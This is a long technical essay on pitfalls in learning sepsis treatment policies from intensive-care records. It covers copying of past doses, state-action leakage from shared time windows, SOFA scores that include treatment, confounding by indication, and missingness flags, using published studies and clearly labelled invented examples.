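Many actions were too rare in a given state for anyone to estimate what follows them. If clinicians had chosen an action 20 times or fewer in a state, the simulator treats it as a random choice among the actions they had chosen more often. As a result, simulated patients have the same 0.78 probability of survival under a policy that picks actions at random as under the estimated clinician policy, compared with 0.88 under the best possible policy. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to guide the care of real patients.

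Gross used a model checker, a program that calculates exact probabilities in a finite model instead of estimating them from sample runs. Across all possible policies, the probability of survival in the simulator ranges from 0.633 to 0.8751. Gross first trained the network to imitate the optimal policy that the model checker had computed. The network then practised in the simulator for 25,000 stays, while a safety layer replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. After training, the network reached the maximum survival probability of 0.8751.

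A standard evaluation would end there, but the model checker also showed how the policy treated patients. The policy gave no treatment in 32.4% of states and the maximum fluid level without a vasopressor in 20.4%. About 22% of simulated patients survived without ever receiving treatment, 54% received the maximum fluid level without a vasopressor at some point, and 10% reached the highest level of both fluid and vasopressor. None of these figures looks alarming, but they don't show which features the network used.

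To find that out, Gross used two methods. One, feature pruning, removes an input from the network by setting all the weights leading from it to zero. The model checker then recomputes the exact survival probability, and the size of the change measures how much the policy depended on that input. Of the 47 features, pruning input_4hourly, the total fluid given in the previous four hours, lowered the survival probability the most.

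Permutation ranking leaves the network unchanged and randomly shuffles the values of one feature at a time, keeping the other 46 fixed. It then ranks the features in each state by how much shuffling them changes the network's choice of action. The previous fluid dose ranked first in 93.4% of states, and every simulated patient passed through at least one of those states. Gross concludes that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust whatever treatment the patient was just given, and that it could fail where past dosing and the patient's condition are less closely linked than in the simulator.

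Two different methods single out the same feature, which is good evidence that the policy relies on it. This doesn't show that the policy ignores everything else, because a feature can rank first in a state by a narrow margin. Shuffling can also create impossible patients, such as one with no recent fluid but a fluid balance that implies several litres. The predicted failure is untested, because Gross ran the policy only in an environment where it is optimal and the reliance does no harm.

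The source of the dependence is also less obvious than in a cloned tree, because this network was trained to imitate a computed optimum and was not trained directly on the clinicians' choices. The dependence probably comes from the simulator's rule about rare actions, which counts an action as a distinct option in a state only if clinicians often took it there. After a large fluid dose, clinicians may well have often given more. If so, the best available action varies with the last dose even for a policy optimized only for survival.

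### The copycat problem

Researchers in robotics and self-driving cars met the same problem earlier. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a network that learns to drive from camera images showing a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded braking very well. It fails on the road because the light comes on only after the car brakes. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard covered drives well.

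They tested this by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the input in simple control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, for example, a small number in the corner of the screen showed the last move. All the networks predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly, and in Pong adding the number improved the predictions. When the networks had to act, those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it or failed completely.

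The paper also cites a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. A network that received the car's past positions had a lower prediction error than one that did not (0.834 against 0.989), but it drove about half as far, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, narrowed the problem to past actions and called it the copycat problem. In their example, a car waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. A policy that repeats the previous action is right except at the moment the driver switches from brake to throttle. If it drove the car, it would wait at the light forever. Wen and colleagues expect the copycat problem when consecutive actions are strongly correlated and the model can easily recover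 the last action from its input. Sepsis data usually meet the first condition because infusions persist, and they meet the second because researchers include the last dose in the state as its own column.

To detect copying, Wen and colleagues measured how well the previous nine actions predict the next one, for both the expert and the cloned policy. The cloned policy was more predictable than the expert in all six simulated robot tasks. For a simulated humanoid, its prediction error was less than a thirtieth of the expert's. The more predictable a clone was relative to its expert, the worse it tended to perform. One walking robot fell over because its knee kept repeating the last movement, and some clones of a running robot never started to move.

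A treatment tree can fail in the same way because its advice changes its own future input. In the records, the last dose reflects a clinician's judgement. If staff followed the tree, the last dose would be whatever the tree had recommended four hours earlier. A tree that recommends no drug whenever none was given before would keep an untreated patient untreated, and one that recommends the drug whenever it was given before would never wean anybody. If staff overrule the tree whenever a patient changes, it does less harm but is also less useful, because it recommends the new dose one window after the clinician has chosen it.

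The current dose is one of the proper reasons for choosing the next one, unlike a brake light, which has no influence on a good driver's decision to brake. Choudhary and colleagues point out that vasopressor doses should change gradually, since abrupt changes can cause high blood pressure or disturb the heart's rhythm, and that a policy which considers only the current state may jump between doses. Clinicians also need to know the dose to interpret a blood pressure that the drug is maintaining. Removing past treatment from the state would therefore remove the shortcut, but also information that a good decision needs.

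Most of the remedies from robotics do not carry over easily to intensive care. De Haan and colleagues find the true causes of the expert's actions by asking the expert about selected situations or by running candidate policies and comparing results, but nobody can run candidate policies on septic patients to see which ones fail. Wen and colleagues need only recorded demonstrations. They train a network to discard information about the last action from its learned representation unless the next action shares it, but an ordinary tree has no learned representation.

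*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) uses experiments that start the system from chosen conditions to find misleading inputs, then hides them. On two simple control tasks, its policy performed nearly as well as one whose misleading inputs the researchers had removed by hand. Patients, however, cannot be restarted from chosen conditions. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where human demonstrators looked to steer a network towards what mattered to them, but hospital databases contain no such recordings.

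### Why the average looks good

The average hides the failure in the invented windows at the start of this section. A rule that repeats the previous window's treatment is right in the 160 windows where the drug continued and the 795 where it stayed off, or 95.5% of the total. Its AUROC is 92. It is wrong in all 45 windows where staff changed the treatment, 25 where they started the drug and 20 where they stopped it. On those 45 alone, its AUROC would be 0, because the rule ranks every stop above every start.

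Suppose a second model uses blood pressure and lactate. It predicts 30 of the 45 changes correctly but also predicts a change in 40 windows where nothing changed, so it is right in 945 windows, or 94.5%. A researcher who chooses by accuracy would still pick the rule that copies the previous treatment, which is right in 95.5% of windows but misses all 45 changes.

Calibration, which compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, does not reveal a tree's reliance on past treatment either. In the sepsis data of Matsson and colleagues, the tree using only the previous action had a calibration error of 0.1%, as did the tree that also used the observations. The tree using only the observations had an error of 0.3%. A model can correctly predict that 3% of untreated patients will start a vasopressor in the next window without identifying which patients will.

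The rare changes also have a large effect on off-policy evaluation, which divides a patient's weight by the estimated probability of each recorded action. In the invented data, a model that uses only the previous window gives a start a probability of 25 in 820, so starting the drug multiplies the weight by about 33. A model that also uses blood pressure gives 20 of the 25 starts a probability of 20%, so each of those multiplies the weight by 5. These factors multiply over the whole stay. Matsson and colleagues found that, in their arthritis patients, the product grew much faster when the model had only the last treatment, or the last treatment and the current visit, than when it had a fuller history. When the products are large, the evaluation depends on a few patients.

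A model can also fit well overall and still respond wrongly to a single variable. In an abstract for a medical informatics symposium, Ren and Liao describe MedDT, a sepsis model that learned from past records and is not a tree. They report that it recommended lower vasopressor doses as lactate rose, the opposite of what resuscitation guidelines call for. They found the error by changing the lactate value and watching the recommended dose.

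Scoring a tree separately on windows in which treatment changed, or on the first window, would show whether it only copies the previous treatment. Some researchers also fit one tree to predict whether treatment changes and another to predict what it changes to. The second tree is trained only on the changes, so repeating the last dose is always wrong.

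## How does a treatment get into a blood pressure reading?

When a tree splits on mean arterial pressure, the split looks like it concerns physiology, but a drug may have produced the reading. The role of treatment is easier to see when the tree splits on the last vasopressor dose.

Suppose a patient's mean pressure is 55 mmHg at 08:00, below the 65 that clinicians usually aim for in septic shock. A nurse starts norepinephrine, a vasopressor, at 08:30, and the pressure recovers by 09:00. The half-hourly readings from 08:00 to 11:30 are 55, 57, 75, 77, 78, 78, 78 and 78, so the average for the 08:00 to 12:00 window is 72. If a researcher takes both the state and the action from that window, the resulting row pairs a pressure of 72 with a vasopressor, and a tree trained on many such rows learns to give the drug at a normal pressure.

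This is leakage, because the 72 did not exist when the nurse decided, and the drug helped to produce it. The action also records only the peak dose in the window, so a drug started at 08:05 gets the same label as one started at 11:50, although the average pressure reflects almost four hours of treatment in the first case and ten minutes in the second.

The correction is to take the state from the window before the action. For example, readings of 68, 67, 65, 62, 60, 57, 55 and 54 from 04:00 to 07:30 average 61.

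| Pairing | Pressure in the row | Action in the row |
|---|---|---|
| Same window | 72 (08:00 to 12:00) | Vasopressor (08:00 to 12:00) |
| Corrected | 61 (04:00 to 08:00) | Vasopressor (08:00 to 12:00) |

The reading of 72 stays in the data as the state for the next decision, which covers 12:00 to 16:00. It belongs there because the staff could see it at noon.

### What the wrong pairing does to a tree

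Suppose there are 1,000 invented windows from patients who had no vasopressor in the previous window. Staff started the drug in 100 of them, and it usually worked, so the average pressure for the same window was 65 or higher in 80 of those 100. In the previous window, the average was below 65 in 70 of the 100 cases. In the other 30, the patient collapsed too suddenly for the average to fall that far. Among the 900 windows without a start, the example assumes 60 averages below 65, whether the pressure comes from the same window or the previous one.

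| Pairing | Below 65 | Drug started | 65 or above | Drug started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same window | 80 windows | 20 (25%) | 920 windows | 80 (9%) |
| Corrected | 130 windows | 70 (54%) | 870 windows | 30 (3%) |

Splitting blood pressure at 65 reduces Gini impurity by 0.057 with the corrected pairing but by only 0.004 with the same-window pairing. The same-window pairing therefore makes blood pressure look almost useless, and the tree can easily split on a charting feature instead. It also changes the advice for patients below 65. A tree that recommends the most common action in each leaf recommends the drug for them with the corrected pairing and recommends withholding it with the same-window pairing.

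Windows in which an infusion was already running can produce the opposite error. Staff adjust the dose to keep the pressure just above its target, so the pressures in these windows cluster in a narrow band. If 150 windows with a vasopressor and 100 without one lie between 65 and 75, the leaf for that band recommends the drug, even for an untreated patient with a stable pressure of 70. A clinician who consulted the same tree at 08:00 would enter 55, the only number available, and be advised to wait.

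Shifting the state back by one window fixes the rows where treatment starts, but the crowded band remains because a patient on a steady infusion also had a drug-maintained pressure in the previous window. Only adding the earlier dose as a column beside the pressure can separate those patients from untreated ones.

### How common the error is

About 80% of the sepsis papers that Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo (2026) reviewed took the patient's state and the treatment action from the same time window. They found that the resulting policies would overtreat or undertreat in nearly half of patient states. In simulation, a policy learned from data paired this way did not change mortality, while one learned from corrected data cut it by 8 to 10%.

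The 80% is the most worrying of these figures for anyone reading a published treatment tree. The pairing happens before anyone chooses a type of model, so a tree grown from the same rows as a neural network has the same fault. The mortality figures are harder to apply to patients. A simulation can show that the pairing alone can eliminate a benefit, but the size of the benefit depends on the simulator. "Nearly half of states" also doesn't mean nearly half of patients, because some states are far more common than others.

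A reader cannot detect the fault from the finished tree. The node is labeled "mean arterial pressure ≤ 65" under either pairing, and the diagram doesn't show the hours over which the pressure was averaged. The reader can find them only in the methods section or the code.

### What the correction costs

The corrected state contains only what the staff could have known, but it may leave out the reading they acted on. In the example, the 55 at 08:00 falls in the same window as the drug, so the corrected row contains 61. If the pressure had held at 75 all night and collapsed at 08:00, the corrected row would pair 75 with a vasopressor. That would look as odd as the faulty row, where the 72 was a result of treatment, but here the reading would be out of date.

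Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens with insulin. Among 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV, they found 39,342 glucose readings above the safe range that were followed by an increase in the infusion rate, with a median delay of 14 minutes. They also found 2,049 readings below the range that were followed by a decrease or a stop, with a median delay of 8 minutes. They then built the state from the window before the action, as the correction requires. In more than 70% of the pairs, the reading and the response fell in the same window, so the reading appeared in the data as a consequence of the change it had prompted. This share rose with the width of the window.

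Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. If a response follows a reading after a delay *d*, and the pair can fall anywhere relative to the window boundaries, the chance that both land in the same window of width *w* is

$$1 - \frac{d}{w}$$

For a delay of 14 minutes, this is 77% with one-hour windows and 94% with four-hour windows. Frost and colleagues did not test vasopressor data, but these are unlikely to do better, because staff probably respond to a collapsing blood pressure at least as fast as to a high glucose.

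The delay also makes the state out of date. If readings are spread evenly over the previous window and treatment starts at a random moment in the current one, the average reading is one window old when treatment starts. With four-hour windows, that is four hours, which is a long time in septic shock. Frost and colleagues conclude that researchers should keep decisions at their natural times and use methods that handle irregular intervals. They tested this advice in a simulated trial.

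### Would shorter windows help?

Shorter windows make the state more current. Sun and Tang compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours. All four versions used the corrected pairing, so the comparison shows the effect of width but not of misalignment. They used the same 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III for each width and scaled the fluid levels to match, so level 2 began at 125 mL for one-hour windows and 500 mL for four-hour windows.

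Their policies were neural networks, not trees. Each could choose only actions that clinicians were estimated to be reasonably likely to take. In one version that estimate was fixed in advance, using the most similar recorded states, and in the other a network learned it during training. Sun and Tang then tested every policy on data divided into time steps of each width, repeating or combining its actions to fit, so that one-hour and eight-hour policies faced the same tests.

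The table gives results for the fixed version on two of the four test sets. The value estimates come from weighted importance sampling, on a scale where 100 means everyone survives. The clinicians scored 94.1.

| Window used to learn the policy | Value, 1-hour test data | Effective sample size | Value, 4-hour test data | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 48 | 94.9 | 163 |
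| 2 hours | 96.3 | 47 | 94.9 | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 26 | 94.9 | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 50 | 94.4 | 144 |

On one-hour data, the four-hour policy has the highest estimated value, but that estimate is based on the equivalent of 26 of the roughly 2,750 stays in the test set. Sun and Tang prefer the one-hour and two-hour policies, which were steadier across the tests. On four-hour data, the first three policies are practically the same, and the 95% intervals for all four include the clinicians' score. The pattern changed with the learned version of the clinicians' behaviour, and 12 of 32 value estimates fell below the clinicians' score, compared with 7 of 32 with the fixed version.

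No single window width was best on the other measures either. The network that summarised each patient's history predicted the next observations with an error of 0.229 for one-hour windows and 0.436 for eight-hour windows, partly because predicting eight hours ahead is harder. Imitation of clinicians was best with four-hour windows, where the AUROC averaged over the 25 actions was 0.814, compared with 0.772 for one-hour windows.

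The study is therefore only weak evidence for shorter windows, and its limits affect the patients of most interest here. To compare the same stays at every width, Sun and Tang kept only stays of at least eight hours, which excludes anyone who died or left sooner. They also report that the learned policies chose actions in very different proportions than clinicians did.

### A severity score that counts treatment

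A researcher can correct an average taken over the wrong hours, but SOFA includes treatment by design. *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* explains that the score gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, for a total of up to 24. In the original version, a mean pressure below 70 without drugs scores one cardiovascular point, norepinephrine at up to 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute scores three, and a higher dose scores four. The lungs get points for a low ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the inhaled gas, but only patients on breathing support can get three or four.

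A patient might have a pressure of 62 (one point), an oxygen ratio of 150 without breathing support (two points), and four points for the other organs, for a SOFA total of 7. Staff start norepinephrine at 0.08 and connect a ventilator. Even if the oxygen ratio and the other organs stay unchanged, the cardiovascular and lung parts both rise to three points, so the total is 10. A tree with a split at SOFA 8 then moves this patient to another branch because of what the staff did.

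Counting treatment in the score makes sense for measuring severity. A patient who needs norepinephrine to reach a pressure of 75 is sicker than one who has 75 without it, and pressure alone would not show the difference. But the score also depends on when a unit starts treatment. If one hospital starts norepinephrine when pressure falls to 65 and another waits until 60, a patient with a pressure of 63 gets three points in the first and one in the second. A cut-off learned in one hospital then selects different patients in the other.

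If SOFA comes from the same window as the action, starting the drug raises the score in the same row where the tree must predict that start, so a split that appears to use severity can partly use the action itself. If SOFA comes from the previous window, it includes the previous dose, so splitting on it gives the tree another way to copy earlier treatment.

*Does SOFA-2 improve mortality prediction in sepsis?* notes that the original SOFA score had not changed since 1996. Intensive care specialists revised it in 2025, and treatment now earns points directly in four of the six organ systems, up from two. According to Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, the cardiovascular part now covers more drugs, with equivalent doses, and mechanical support of the circulation. The lung part counts non-invasive support, such as high-flow oxygen through the nose, and machines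 that oxygenate blood outside the body. Dialysis counts towards the kidney points, and treatment for delirium towards the brain points. Only the liver and clotting parts still rest on a laboratory value alone, bilirubin and platelets respectively.

The revised thresholds also change what a given score means. *SOFA-2 Update*, a medical newsletter, gives one point for a pressure below 70 and two for low-dose norepinephrine. *Prognostic discrimination of SOFA-2 vs. SOFA-1*, a study of sepsis patients, gives two points for dopamine alone at up to 20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and counts only infusions that ran for at least an hour. Applied to three invented patients, the rules give these cardiovascular points:

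| Patient | Original SOFA | SOFA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure 62, no drug | 1 | 1 |
| Pressure 75 on norepinephrine at 0.05 | 3 | 2 |
| Pressure 75 on dopamine at 18 | 4 | 2 |

A tree trained with the original score would therefore misplace some patients if a hospital's software supplied the new one, even if the patients and their care had not changed. Lobo and colleagues recommend calculating both scores for a time so that researchers can work out how they correspond.

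Some rules in the revision make the score depend less on local resources. Hospitals without dialysis can count patients who would qualify for it, and patients who do not get advanced breathing support because it is unavailable can still get points for their oxygen ratio. But the score still depends on whether clinicians choose to use the equipment they have.

The score also depends on the length of time it covers. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, a validation study in MIMIC-IV, used the worst value for each organ in the first 24 hours of intensive care. If a treatment tree uses a score calculated over a day, a vasopressor that staff stopped twenty hours ago can still raise that score, even if a separate column correctly shows a dose of zero for the last four hours.

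These points are not objections to using SOFA to describe organ failure. In *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025), the AUROC was 0.79 for SOFA-2 and 0.77 for the original SOFA, with overlapping intervals. A score meant to describe illness can include treatment because treatment is a good sign of how ill a patient is, but this becomes a problem when the same score helps to decide the treatment.

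SOFA can influence a policy even when it is left out of the state. *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise*, a sepsis study that used a neural network, left the score out of its 37 input features but used changes in it during the stay to compute the reward. Under the original SOFA rules, starting norepinephrine at a pressure of 62 adds two points, so the learner receives a penalty for starting treatment, whatever the drug does for the patient. It receives a reward for stopping the drug, provided the pressure holds. Raghu and colleagues used a reward with a SOFA term that creates the same incentive. A tree distilled from such a network would reflect these incentives even if it had no splits on SOFA.

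### Doses from the same window

The most direct overlap would be a state that contains the dose the policy is supposed to choose. This could occur in the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, and in the ICU-Sepsis simulator, which Choudhary and colleagues built by the same procedure. The simulator's state has columns for fluid and vasopressor dose.

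For the window from 08:00 to 12:00, the fluid column could hold what the patient received from 04:00 to 08:00, which the staff know at 08:00, or what the patient received from 08:00 to 12:00, which is the action itself. Its name, input_4hourly, fits both. Choudhary and colleagues give the state and the action the same step number, and the main text of their paper does not specify which four hours the column covers. We therefore can't tell from the published description alone whether these states contain the action.

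*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a later sepsis study on the same data, could have a similar overlap. It lists "intake/output events" among its physiological parameters, and its state combines the current four-hour step with the three before it. Intake means fluid that staff gave. If the current step covers the window whose treatment the policy must choose, the state already includes the fluid given as part of that treatment.

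A tree would split on such a column immediately. In the earlier invented windows, splitting on the dose from the same window would remove all 0.302 of the impurity, compared with 0.218 for the previous window's treatment. Near-perfect prediction of clinicians' doses is therefore a warning sign that the inputs may include the dose being predicted. The trees that Matsson and colleagues gave only the previous doses scored 90.6 on sepsis, which is about what persistence can explain and well below what a copy of the action would produce.

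Anyone with the data can check whether the state contains the action by grouping the values in the dose column into the five action levels and comparing them with the recorded action row by row. The state contains the action if they agree in every row. Persistence in dosing alone produces high but imperfect agreement.

In ICU-Sepsis, clustering would blur any overlap, since one state can contain patients who received different doses. An overlap would still offer another explanation for why the network Gross examined relied so heavily on input_4hourly. In a cluster with a high fluid total, clinicians would have chosen large volumes in that same window, and those actions would be common enough for the simulator to treat them as real options. Persistence from one window to the next would produce the same dependence, so Gross's result does not distinguish between the two explanations.

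Deleting the two dose columns would not rule out an overlap. A running fluid balance rises with each infusion, so a model that receives the balance for two consecutive windows can estimate how much fluid was given, and a tree can approximate the subtraction with a few splits. Taking the whole state from the window before the action fixes this for the dose, the balance, the SOFA score and the average pressure at once, because each then reflects only earlier treatment.

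## What does such a split reveal, and is it always a mistake?

Suppose the top node of a policy tree splits on whether the patient's vasopressor dose is above zero. That split can be interpreted in four ways, depending on what caused the dose and what the dose affects. One interpretation is a reason to delete the dose column, and another is a strong reason to keep it.

### Four readings of one split

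The dose may come from the same time window as the treatment the tree has to choose. In that case the action affects the recorded state, and the split is leakage. The test is whether someone at the bedside could have read the value when they made the decision. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, applied this rule to their sepsis data by ending a window when staff gave a treatment and moving later measurements into the next one. Whether a split is leakage also depends on which columns count as treatment. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the oxygen fraction one of three treatments that a sepsis policy chooses, whereas Raghu and colleagues listed it among the physiological variables. The current window's oxygen setting would therefore reveal part of the action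 in the benchmark, but not in a study where the policy chooses only fluid and vasopressors.

The dose may instead stand for a judgement that no column records, which is confounding by indication. A doctor sees that a patient has mottled skin and has become confused, worries, and turns up the infusion. The worry leads to this dose and the next, and the illness behind it makes death more likely. It helps to ask what the staff knew that made them act, and whether another column records it. Often none does. According to Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, nurses often recognise that a patient is getting worse by intuition rather than from routine vital signs.

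A running infusion can also matter in its own right. It holds up the blood pressure, and stopping it abruptly is dangerous, so the earlier dose affects both the patient's present condition and the effect of whatever staff do next. This makes it a legitimate part of the state. One way to check is to imagine changing only that feature. If someone had switched off the pump an hour ago, the right next step might well be different, whereas cancelling a lactate order would not make the patient sicker or change the treatment needed.

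Lastly, the dose may reflect local habit. If nurses in one hospital try to lower every infusion after the morning round, the dose at noon depends partly on the timetable as well as on the patient's condition. If the same patient would have a different dose in another hospital or on another shift, the tree will send similar patients down different branches when it moves to a new hospital or when its own hospital revises the protocol.

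A split on whether staff measured lactate has the same four readings:

| Reading | Why a lactate test predicts a vasopressor |
|---|---|
| Leakage | Staff start the drug at 08:30 and check lactate at 09:00 to see whether it is working |
| Confounding by indication | A worried doctor orders both the test and the drug |
| Legitimate part of the state | A lactate of 4.0 from this hour is a better reason to treat than one carried forward for fourteen hours |
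| Local habit | The unit tests everyone at 5 am and changes treatment on the 8 am round |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and all four strengthen the association between the test and the drug, so Gini impurity cannot distinguish them. The legitimate explanation also holds only in combination with the lactate value, because a recent test makes the result more trustworthy but does not by itself justify giving the drug.

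### A treatment that looks harmful

Confounding by indication does the most damage when a policy learns from outcomes, because it can reverse the apparent effect of a treatment. Take 1,000 invented patients, 400 of whom worry the clinician. Nobody writes the worry down. Clinicians treat 75% of the patients who worry them and 10% of the others, with these results:

| Patients | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
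|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician worried (400) | 300 | 90 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Clinician not worried (600) | 60 | 3 (5%) | 540 | 54 (10%) |
| All (1,000) | 360 | 93 (25.8%) | 640 | 94 (14.7%) |

Treatment lowers mortality in both groups, by ten percentage points in one and five in the other. But an analyst who has only the bottom row sees 25.8% mortality with treatment and 14.7% without it, and concludes that treatment raises mortality. The comparison is unfair because 300 of the 360 treated patients were worrying cases, compared with 100 of the 640 untreated ones.

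Now suppose staff order a lactate test for exactly the patients who worry them. The records then contain a column that matches the worry, and the analyst can compare treated with untreated patients separately among those with an order and those without. Weighting the two groups by size gives the mortality to expect if everyone got the treatment, and if nobody did:

$$0.4 \times 0.30 + 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.15 \qquad\qquad 0.4 \times 0.40 + 0.6 \times 0.10 = 0.22$$

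Treatment would prevent 70 deaths per 1,000 patients. Splitting on the lab-order flag has removed the bias, even though ordering a test does nothing for the patient. This works only if worry is the sole factor that affects both treatment and death.

The split also works only if test orders closely follow staff's worry. Suppose staff order the test for 90% of the patients who worry them and 10% of the others. Among patients with an order, mortality is then 29.5% with treatment and 28.8% without it. Among patients without an order, it is 13.9% with treatment and 10.6% without it. Treatment still looks slightly harmful in both groups, by a weighted average of 2.2 percentage points, when it actually lowers mortality by 7 points. The split therefore removes only about half the bias.

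Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found a related problem in policies learned from 19,275 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. The policies, which were not trees, tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Clinicians treat most of these patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the data contain hardly any who went untreated. The algorithm therefore rated a rarely tried option as possibly better than treatments with known poor outcomes. Having a severity score in the data did not prevent this, because adjusting for severity requires both treated and untreated patients at each severity level.

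Gottesman and colleagues also stress that no statistical check can confirm the records contain every factor that influenced both treatment and outcome. Only people who know how clinicians make treatment decisions can judge that.

### When everyone gets the test

A tree that imitates the clinicians in the example would split on the lactate order and treat only patients who had one, since the clinicians treated 75% of those patients and 10% of the rest. If staff order the test for exactly the patients they are worried about, this rule treats 400 patients and 180 die, slightly fewer than the 187 who died under the clinicians' own decisions.

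Then the hospital adds lactate to the routine morning blood tests. All 1,000 patients now have an order, so the rule treats them all, although their conditions haven't changed. With the mortality figures above, this happens to reduce deaths from 180 to 150, because treatment helps everyone. But suppose treatment raises mortality among the 600 other patients from 10% to 15%, perhaps because they don't need it and its side effects harm them. The switch to routine testing then raises deaths from 180 to 210.

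The opposite change does harm under either assumption. If the laboratory starts filing the test under a new name that the software does not recognise, no patient appears to have an order, the rule treats nobody, and 220 die.

Learning from survival instead of imitating clinicians would not avoid the problem. When treatment harms the patients clinicians are not worried about, "treat if ordered" is the flag-based rule with the lowest mortality in the training data, so minimizing mortality would produce it too.

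Lu and colleagues explain why a feature can belong in the estimate of a treatment's effect but not in the rule for giving the treatment. A confounder affects both treatment and outcome, so leaving it out biases the estimate. An effect modifier changes how much a treatment helps, and a good treatment rule depends on effect modifiers. Lu and colleagues add that confounders "may not be good inputs to treatment decision rules". In the altered example, the illness that worries the clinician is both a confounder and an effect modifier, because it raises the risk of death and determines whether treatment helps. The lactate order is only a proxy for that illness, and it works only as long as staff order the test when they are worried. The order therefore belongs in the effect estimate but is unsafe in the treatment rule. Researchers can adjust for such a feature when estimating the effect and still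 bar it from the tree.

In their heparin study, Fleming and colleagues also ran a version with the missingness flags in the evaluation but not in the policy. The four value estimates changed by 0.004 to 0.019, far less than their standard deviations, so this real example can't show whether the separation helps.

### A simulation of changing habits

Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, simulated a change in testing habits with a risk model, not a treatment policy. The risk of an outcome in 20,000 simulated people depended on two variables, one of which nobody ever measured. The other was missing for about half of them, more often for people at low risk. Groenwold compared a model that had a flag for the missing value with one that filled the gaps with plausible values (multiple imputation), and scored how well each ranked people by risk, where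 0.5 is guessing:

| Testing when the model is in use | Model with flag | Multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Same habits as in the training data | 0.699 | 0.622 |
| Everyone tested | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| Half tested, at random | 0.541 | 0.663 |

While doctors' testing habits stay the same, the flag model outperforms even a model trained and tested on complete data (0.663), because whether someone was tested also reflects the variable that nobody measured. When everyone is tested, the flag model still ranks people as well as the imputation model does, but it overstates their risk by about ten percentage points on average, because it learned what a measured value means among people whom doctors chose to test, who were at higher risk. The imputation model understates risk by about four points. When testing is random, the flag model is only slightly better than guessing. These results come from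 a single artificial dataset, so their sizes mean little for real hospitals, but their direction follows from how the flag works.

Groenwold expects such changes to be more likely when doctors can see what the model uses. Doctors may keep ordering tests as before if software flags high-risk patients in the background, but they may order differently if a printed score chart shows them which tests count. A policy tree is closer to the score chart. A doctor who can see that a lactate order leads to the vasopressor branch may hold back the order to avoid that advice, or place one to get it. The readability that makes trees attractive could therefore weaken the pattern behind a split on charting.

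*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022) studies the general case, in which record-keeping changes but patients' health does not. It shows that when the data include flags for missing values, such a change is a covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but their relation to the outcome does not. This is one of the easier kinds of change to correct for. Without flags, that relation may change too, and the model needs adapting.

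This is an argument for recording missingness, but it doesn't apply to the lactate order in the example. Under the clinicians' own treatment, mortality among patients with an order was 32.5% before routine testing and would be 18.7% after it, so the relation between the flag and the outcome changes. The result requires that whether a value is missing be unrelated to anything unrecorded about the patient, but doctors order lactate partly because of worries that the record doesn't capture.

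### What goes wrong without past treatment

The case for including past treatment in the state is stronger. Lu and colleagues trained a neural network policy on one-hour windows of data from 7,956 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, with and without the total dose of fluid and vasopressor each patient had already received. Without the totals, the network recommended a vasopressor at every time point, and it recommended 1.6 to 1.8 times as much vasopressor and 1.7 to 3.1 times as much fluid as it did with them. When they replaced the component that summarises the patient's history with a similar one, the version without past treatment recommended the maximum dose of both treatments most of the time.

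They attribute this to harm from treatment accumulating. Clinicians are less likely to give more fluid to patients who have already had a lot of it, and these patients are also more likely to die. If the state omits the earlier fluid, they make the untreated group look worse than it should.

For example, suppose 300 of 1,000 patients have already had a lot of fluid and half of them will die, while 20% of the other 700 will die. Another litre makes no difference to survival, and clinicians give it to 20% of the heavily treated patients and 60% of the rest. Mortality is then 23.8% with the litre and 33.8% without it, so a useless litre seems to save one patient in ten. Omitting treatment history therefore makes the litre look helpful, whereas omitting clinicians' worry about a patient makes treatment look harmful.

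Lu and colleagues could not determine which policy was best for patients, so they compared only how often each policy recommended each dose. The results also varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and varied most when treatment history was left out. But a policy that gives every patient a vasopressor at every hour is plainly wrong, whatever the exact multiples.

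Which summary of past treatment to include is less clear. Gottesman and colleagues say that whether the last dose, the cumulative dose or every single dose matters depends on the clinical problem. The choice also affects how easily a tree can copy clinicians. The last dose shows whether the drug was already being given, which is nearly all the information needed to copy them. The cumulative dose stays high after staff stop the drug, so it is probably harder to copy from, but it is also less useful to a clinician who wants to know what is supporting the patient's blood pressure now.

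Other work supports keeping past treatment. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, which several of the same researchers published in 2019, argues that neither a person nor an AI can dose a vasopressor well without knowing what happened to the patient over the last 24 hours. Liang and colleagues, whose sepsis policy uses both charting features and past treatment, study models that track a patient's hidden condition over time. They prove that if the tracked condition does not respond to treatment, the learner gets no signal that early treatment affects later survival.

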